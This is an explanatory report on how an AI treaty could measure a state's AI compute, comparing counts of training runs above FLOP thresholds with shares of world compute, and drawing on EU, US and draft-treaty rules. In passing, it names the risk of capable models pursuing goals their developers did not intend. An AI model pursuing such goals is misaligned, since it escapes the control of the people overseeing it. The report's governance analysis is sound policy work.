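# Counting frontier training runs or total compute share: two ways to measure a state's AI compute for treaty duties

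## What the two measures count

Frontier-threshold counting and total-share counting are two ways to measure a state's artificial-intelligence (AI) computing. Frontier-threshold counting covers only the largest training runs, those at or above a fixed threshold. Training runs are the long computations that produce new AI models. Total-share counting measures all the computing power ("compute") a state has for AI, whatever the state and its companies use it for, as a percentage of the world's total.

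An AI treaty whose duties rise with each state's contribution to a risk would need a figure for each state's AI compute. Climate law has tied duties to contribution for decades, under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. That principle has been disputed, and Rajamani's *Untangling the Gordian knot* examines how far the International Court of Justice has settled the disputes.

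Proposals for AI treaties mostly classify AI systems rather than states. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposed binding rules on extreme risks that would apply only to systems above a "compute-and-capability threshold". According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, such proposals usually set a threshold of training compute and regulate the AI that exceeds it. There are several ways to turn a threshold for systems into a score for states.

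### The units

Training an AI model comes down to an enormous amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic step on a chip is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its developer spent on training it. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, which engineers give in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to mix up because the abbreviations are nearly identical, but they differ as distance differs from speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. (This assumes that the chip runs at full speed all week. In real training runs chips fall well short of that.)

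For a whole cluster of chips, the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips reach.

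Developers can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For "dense" large language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission accepts any method whose result is accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have gone slightly past 10^25.

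Inference, which follows training, is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Training ends after some total amount of compute, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Both can run on the same chips, so an observer cannot tell which is happening just by seeing a building full of AI chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes distinguishing training from inference the starting point of chip monitoring.

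The line between training and inference isn't clear either, because developers often use one model to write synthetic text and then train another model on it. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate that text as training compute if the text is not public, including compute spent on samples the developer discards. It lets developers leave out evaluations, exploratory experiments, and the training of a large "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because the fine-tuning that follows usually adds around 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew, leaving aside one small robotics model). Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the choice between the two rules probably matters more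 now.

Adding up a state's chips requires another unit, because the chips differ so much. The H100-equivalent expresses any AI chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips match one H100, and roughly 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips equal 460,000 H100-equivalents.

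All of this rests on specifications on paper. An H100-equivalent leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how fast a fleet can run a model. The gap can be large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity.

### How much is 10^25 FLOP?

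Two thresholds come up often in this subject, 10^25 FLOP from the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP from the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110. Numbers this large are hard to interpret until one converts them into how many chips would have to run for how many days.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (The specification sheet on the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion, but that is with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without it the value is half.) Suppose that a developer runs 20,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation. Each second, the cluster performs

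20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

It needs 1.25 million seconds to reach 10^25, which is about two weeks. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, or about five months.

These times depend somewhat on the assumptions. At 50% utilisation, which the European Commission uses in its worked examples, the cluster reaches 10^25 in under twelve days. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would make a bigger difference. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so at 40% utilisation the time would fall from two weeks to one.

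A great many organisations could afford the smaller run. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same price, the two-week run above would cost about $12.5 million, because 40% utilisation wastes more chip time than their estimate implies. None of these estimates includes staff or the experiments before the final run.

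### Counting runs above a line

The frontier is the field's name for the largest training runs at a given date. Frontier-threshold counting fixes a line in FLOP and measures a state only by its runs above that line. A treaty could turn those runs into a number for the state in three ways:

- **Any run.** The treaty records whether the state has at least one run above the line. The answer is yes or no.
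- **Number of runs.** The treaty counts the state's runs above the line, and a run just above it weighs as much as one a hundred times larger.
- **Summed FLOP.** The treaty adds up the training compute of the runs above the line, so a run of 10^26 FLOP weighs ten times as much as a run of 10^25.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* already provides something close to the summed version. It adds up the estimated training compute of notable AI models for each year of publication and shows how the total divides between the United States, China and the rest of the world. One important difference from a treaty measure is that the chart includes models listed in a database of notable models, rather than models above a FLOP threshold.

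Whichever version the drafters choose, before they can compute anything they have to decide what period it covers, including whether a run from three years ago still counts and whether it matters if anybody still uses the model. They also need an attribution rule to determine which state a training run or chip is counted for. A company headquartered in one country can train a model in a second, on chips owned by a firm from a third. Poleg divides multinational models among the countries associated with them. A treaty could do the same, or it could assign the whole run to the country where the chips are located.

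### Taking a share of the world's compute

Under total-share counting, a state's score is its AI compute divided by the world's, with both measured in H100-equivalents. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on cumulative chip sales in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 20,000-chip cluster from the example above would be one thousandth of that.

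The numerator includes compute used for research, training and inference, a good deal of which has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest likely includes compute used by smaller language model developers, by companies that run openly available models, and for the recommender systems that pick social media posts and advertisements.

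A state's share of total compute depends on what other states do, but its count of training runs above a fixed threshold does not. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A state that neither bought nor scrapped chips that year would have ended it with a third of its initial share.

The attribution rule matters here too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Compute can also be attributed to a state by the physical location of the chips, and the user, the owner and the chips can be in three different countries.

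Drafters must also decide whether to measure a state's share of installed chips or of chips newly acquired in a period. In a fast-growing market the two shares can differ widely. For example, a state that held 5% of the world's compute at the start of 2025 and acquired 20% of that year's new chips would have ended the year with 15% of the installed stock. The world stock tripled during the year, so two thirds of the chips at the end were new, and the state's share was one third of 5% plus two thirds of 20%. The difference shrinks over a longer period, because recent chips make up most of the stock. The import explorer listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page counts the compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 (72% of it in the United States), and a share over so long a period is close to a share of the stock.

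"Installed" needs its own definition because chips take time to get from the seller to a working data centre. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 corresponds to about 16 million in operation if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. A state whose chips come online faster than average would have a higher score on operational chips than on sales.

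The table applies both measures to five invented states, with the line at 10^25 FLOP.

| State | Training runs in the year | Any run above the line | Number of runs above | Summed FLOP above the line | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.5% |
| B | Four of 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | 4 | 6 × 10^25 | 1% |
| C | One of 5 × 10^26 | Yes | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 6% |
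| D | Ten of 9 × 10^24 | No | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| E | None; its chips only run finished models | No | 0 | 0 | 6% |

State D uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training over the year, 50% more than state B, but scores zero on every version of frontier-threshold counting. States C and E have the same share of world compute, although C trains the largest model of the five and E trains none. State B has the most runs above the threshold, with four, but C's single run uses more than eight times as much training compute as those four combined.

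### Threshold erosion and cliff effects

Threshold erosion is the change over time in what a fixed threshold captures. Training runs grow, so a threshold that once captured a few frontier runs may later capture many ordinary ones. Developers also learn to reach the same capability with less compute, so models as capable as the early frontier ones may fall below it.

A cliff effect is a large jump in duties that follows from a small difference in the measured quantity. For example, if heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a state whose largest training run used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has none of them, while a state whose largest run used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP has them all.

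## What laws and treaty drafts count

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its heavier duties to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in that category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this presumption, so a model above the threshold may still avoid the heavier duties.

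The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

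The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A recital reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of this part of the Act, lists the criteria, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

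A treaty that copied only the EU's numerical threshold would therefore be more rigid than the EU's own rules. Copying the procedure too would let an international body decide that one state's run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP counts and another's run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't, which large states seem unlikely to accept.

Companies also modify each other's models, which complicates counting. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025.

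Suppose that a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company in another country modifies it with a further 6 × 10^24. The second company has used more than a third of the original training compute (5 × 10^24), so it takes on a provider's duties for a systemic-risk model, even though none of its own runs exceeded 10^25. Its state would have a count of zero under a treaty that counts runs above 10^25, but one under a treaty that counts models the EU's way.

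### Has the EU moved its line?

As of late 2026 the threshold is still 10^25. The Act requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the Act itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and reports that a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

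In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

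In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the training compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no proposal to change it appears to have been published.

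This is a discouraging precedent for a treaty with a fixed threshold. The Commission can start changing its threshold by itself, is legally required to do so when necessary, and has been pressed by governments to act. Changing a treaty's threshold might need the agreement of dozens of states, some of which would benefit from keeping the old one. But the systemic-risk duties only began to apply in August 2025, so the Commission may have wanted more experience with them first.

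### US lines at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its threshold ten times higher and imposed lighter duties. A company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government on the training, on how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) and on the results of safety tests. It did not have to change the model or wait for approval.

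For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. It was apparently set there because a much smaller model could be dangerous if it were trained on biology. Applying a treaty with both thresholds would require knowing what data each model was trained on as well as how much compute its training used.

The order also had a separate hardware test, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking of 100 gigabits per second. It applied to connected machines in one data centre, and whoever acquired or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size would reach the order's 10^26-operation threshold for models in about 29 days.

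Like total-share counting, the cluster test covers installed chips whether or not anyone trains on them. But it applies a threshold to each site, so it can miss a great deal of compute. A state with 50 separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have two million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and none of its clusters would reach the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. (Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179. That order came three days later and told agencies to review what they had done under the old one.)

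Two U.S. states have since written the same number into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects small companies from costs they can't bear. The treaty equivalent might be a test of national income, which would excuse a poor country that hosts large runs.

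### The AI Diffusion Framework

A US export rule that no one ever had to comply with is probably the closest any government has come to regulating national shares of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published the rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. It combined a threshold for models, caps for countries and percentage limits for companies.

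The threshold for models was again 10^26 operations. Anyone exporting the weights of a model above it needed a licence, unless a developer had published them.

For chips, BIS sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect BIS to refuse their applications. The caps applied to the middle tier, which included all other countries.

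Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score either way. Scher and colleagues give the TPP of an H100 as 15,824, so the allocation came to about 50,000 H100s. A government that made a security agreement with the United States could double its allocation.

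The allocation did not cap a country's total compute. It excluded small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, and chips that went to companies with "verified end user" status, which BIS would give to companies that met its security standards.

With that status, a cloud company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could build data centres in the middle tier without a licence for each shipment, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

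Like total-share counting, the 7% limit is based on a share of compute, but the share is of one company's compute rather than the world's. It would still have limited a country's world share indirectly, at least for the part that foreign cloud companies supplied. If four cloud companies together owned 60% of the world's AI compute and each put the full 7% in the same country, that country would host 7% of 60%, or 4.2%, of the world's compute from those companies. The rule would not have required an estimate of the world total, which Epoch AI has to infer from sales, because each company knows how many chips it has.

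By Epoch AI's estimates, the country allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.75% of the world's stock at the start of 2025 and 0.25% at the end. The allocation was therefore open to threshold erosion, just as a fixed line in FLOP is, while the 7% limit would have risen as the companies grew.

A treaty drafter could use these units but not the ranking. BIS grouped countries largely by how much it trusted them and restricted what they could acquire. The United States, which has the most compute and many of the largest training runs, was in the least restricted tier, but it would have the heaviest duties under a treaty that assigned duties by how much risk each state contributes.

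On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would burden US companies and harm diplomacy by downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status. The tiers had split the EU, with 10 member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle one.

The episode is weak evidence about how a treaty would fare, because the United States imposed the tiers on other countries, whereas the members of a treaty would have agreed to them. Still, the episode suggests that governments care which tier they are in, and that a formula placing close neighbours in different tiers will attract complaints.

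### What the treaty drafts bind

The one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, sets no compute threshold. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its risk provisions cover AI systems in general. Eight of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) negotiated or signed it, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. The treaty texts that do set compute thresholds are unofficial drafts, mostly by researchers and campaigning organisations.

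*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early full draft, sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Each state party would prohibit the development, possession and use of any civilian or military system above the Moratorium Threshold. It would regulate systems between the two thresholds, requiring developers and users to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, in the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

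In this draft, the size of a system triggers the duty, which every state owes equally. A state with no AI industry makes the same promise as the United States, although it has to do very little to keep it.

The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* has the same structure but sets no number. It leaves the threshold, and the method of calculating it, to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. Developers above the threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Leaving the number to specialists should make it easier to update, but states would sign without knowing which of their companies' models the treaty would cover.

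The most detailed of the drafts is the one by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its lines are:

- **10^24 FLOP:** states prohibit any training run above this.
- **10^23 FLOP:** states prohibit any further training above this on an existing model.
- **10^22 FLOP:** a run between this and 10^24 needs advance approval, and inspectors can monitor it.
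- **16 H100-equivalents:** any larger cluster of chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

The cluster threshold supports the FLOP thresholds. If nobody can legally keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, a secret training run takes too long to be practical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That estimate assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would take five years.

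MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are guesses. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take either, so MIRI chose a threshold well below the 2025 frontier. It also expected a delay of one or two years before any agreement took effect, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, 10^24 FLOP at entry into force would produce capabilities that required 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing.

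This draft sets the same training limits for every party, but some other provisions differ. The United States and China are the initial members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it takes place. Council members also pay the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. Scher and colleagues justify this differentiated responsibility by the two countries' lead in AI. The draft names the two states and has no formula for adding a third once its compute reaches a certain level. The Council itself would decide on new members.

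Miotti's draft and MIRI's would both incidentally collect much of the data needed to count total compute share. Miotti's draft requires states to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and MIRI's requires them to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Both drafts collect this data to catch forbidden training, and neither adds up the chips into a national score.

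### Eight proposals compared

In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals to see whether anyone could enforce them. Four deal mainly with verification methods, so they have no line of their own. The other four are MIRI's draft, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and several co-authors. The table gives the lines from these four and from Miotti's earlier draft. "Supervision" means licensing or monitoring.

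| Draft | Training banned above | Supervision above | Line for computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Supervision above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Supervision above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
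| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Supervision above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, a training run at the lowest threshold would cost about $0.7 million and one at the highest about $700 million. Miotti's threshold rose from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP between 2023 and 2025. This spread would make frontier-threshold counting awkward, since a state could have dozens of runs above one draft's threshold and none above another's.

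*A Narrow Path* limits clusters to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would stop most developers long before the limit on total compute did.

Two drafts with the same number may still count different operations. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by using the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under their rule, a run of 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers would count as about 2 × 10^24, if one converts by bit length.

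Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has rows for total training compute, further training of existing models and computing speed, but none for a state's share of the world's compute. None of the drafts described here assigns duties by such a share.

Two proposals distinguish between states on grounds other than compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one of them, by Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify states that enforce its standards, regardless of how much compute they have. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

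The other, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), comes closer to the climate model. It would assign obligations according to a state's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and it cites the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as a precedent. Technological capacity could well mean compute, but the provision doesn't specify a unit. The provision's stated aim is to relieve developing countries, which face high compliance costs and have little say in decisions. A treaty could do that by exempting poorer states, without measuring differences between the richer states, where most of the compute is.

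### Borrowing a domestic line

Legislators set the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in these laws to identify companies' models, so a treaty that used either one to set a state's duties would be giving it a different purpose. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter", a low-effort way to find the models that deserve a closer look. That closer look can correct the filter's mistakes. If the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, the provider can make that case and the Commission can exempt the model. A treaty that based a state's duties directly on the number of models above the threshold would have no such second stage, so any error in the filter would carry over into those duties.

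The domestic laws also leave out runs that treaty drafters would want to include. The EU AI Act covers models on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them, but excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold, for its own armed forces and never sold it, the Act would place no duties on anyone. Miotti's draft and the conditional treaty both explicitly cover military systems, and a treaty that used the EU's threshold would have to add the same provision.

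## Arguments about which risks each measure tracks

### The case for counting frontier runs

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so regulators need a proxy. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best one currently available, mainly because it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. People will also rely on it more, so its failures will matter more.

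Heim and Koessler's other reasons are practical. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the training compute before they start. A regulator can therefore require precautions during the run, such as protection against theft of the weights. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler suggest that such checks could even support commitments between states.

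Training compute is also hard to game. For a given design and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, but a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

Finally, large runs cost more than small ones, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. This advantage fades as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, which would halve the cost of reaching any fixed threshold over the same period. (Prices don't always follow the trend. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.)

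Most of these practical advantages would also hold for a treaty, but the correlation with risk holds less well. Heim and Koessler offer the threshold only as an initial filter for models, so a state with four models above it doesn't necessarily contribute four times as much risk as a state with one.

### Compute as a crude proxy

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, rejects fixed thresholds even for models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Ansari quotes, she calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, divides the objection into two claims: compute doesn't determine capability, and capability doesn't determine risk.

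In support of the first claim, the primer lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, such as removing duplicates from the training data or teaching the model to use tools. It also gives examples of small models that beat large ones, such as a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that performs better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

Examples like this are weaker evidence than they look because they compare models by number of parameters, while training compute also depends on the amount of data. By the European Commission's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than twice as much as a model with 100 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since two of the smaller models it praises are its own.

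The second claim is harder to dispute, because two models with the same capabilities can differ in risk depending on their training data, safeguards and use. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine, where researchers have clearly linked the measure to the harm.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", citing Hooker. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each of the three were 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on the number of malicious actors and on society's ability to withstand attacks, neither of which depends on the model.

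Capabilities can also arrive suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear because answers are scored as simply right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement, but many dangerous tasks require getting the answer exactly right. A treaty threshold would have to sit just below such a jump to be much use as a warning, and nobody knows in advance where the jumps will be.

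The two sides disagree mainly about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler compare their filter to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment. Such a filter may catch many harmless cases, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because nobody will look at those again.

This is a good reply to the complaint that many large models are harmless, but a poor one to the complaint that some small models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler answer the second complaint only in part, by pointing to separate rules for specialised systems and recommending that the threshold be updated and combined with other metrics, such as the number of users. How much this weakness matters depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. That number probably rises over time, because better software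 reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

The filter argument would therefore support a treaty that requires a state to report on its models and admit inspectors if it has even one run above the threshold. It gives much less support to a treaty that makes a state's duties heavier as its number of runs grows.

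### What total compute makes possible

A count of training runs also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. Ansari notes that developers can make a finished model more capable, and possibly more dangerous, by letting it use more compute on each answer, for instance to reason at length or to write many answers and pick the best. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, inference for widely used systems can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

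Total compute limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, compared with about six for training. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token. If an H100 chip reaches 10% of its peak speed on this work, or 10^14 FLOP/s, it can generate 500 tokens a second, enough to run ten copies at 50 tokens a second each.

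The invented states A and E from the earlier table show how much this can matter. State A trained a model above the threshold and has 0.5% of the world's compute, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents and enough to run a million copies of that model. State E has never trained a model, but with 6% of the world's compute it could run 12 million copies of state A's model if it bought or stole the weights. Frontier-threshold counting gives state A a score of one and state E a score of zero.

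Laboratories also need compute for experiments to find better training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast how long a task AI agents will be able to complete. In their model, investment in compute also improves algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would hold back progress both directly and through slower improvement in algorithms. They assume this link rather than test it, but it's plausible. The link would become stronger if AI systems took over the research, because the same chips would then run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that several frontier companies explicitly aim to automate their research.

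The last argument is about how quickly a state could start a frontier run. State E has a score of zero, but it has 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If it put them all into training at 40% utilisation, they would perform 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s and match state C's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest in the table, in about 12 days. This is a best case, because the chips would need fast links between them and the state would have to stop using them for anything else.

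RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that US export controls on chips affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any individual training run. A government with few chips can give them all to one project, though the country's other companies would then go short. Total compute is therefore a better guide to how widely a state can develop and use AI than to how good its best model is.

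### Compute that serves ordinary uses

The main objection to total-share counting is that it treats a chip that ranks holiday photos the same as one that trains a frontier model. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give a sense of how much this matters:

- **OpenAI** used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference, or 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute.
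- **OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together** used about 20% to 30%. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may add up to 5%.
- **The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta** used roughly 15% between them. Their parent companies owned about a third of the world's compute, but much of it served cloud customers and recommender systems.

This is how Epoch AI arrives at a total of less than half for the five. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, partly because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips. The estimates also include the compute used to answer users' questions, so the share used to develop new frontier models must be smaller still.

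All five companies are American, so ordinary uses probably take up a larger part of the compute in most other countries. A total-share measure would then overstate those countries' contribution relative to the United States'.

The objection may weaken in a few years. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Total compute would then be much closer to frontier compute, at least in the countries where those two companies have their chips.

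Under total-share counting, using chips more safely also doesn't reduce a state's duties. Fist and colleagues propose that, if automated AI research turns out to pose severe risks, governments should encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving users or making models safer. A state that did so would keep the same share of world compute, and therefore the same duties. But its companies could move the chips back fairly quickly. Whether the change should reduce the state's duties depends on whether the treaty's members want to regulate how states use their compute or how they could use it.

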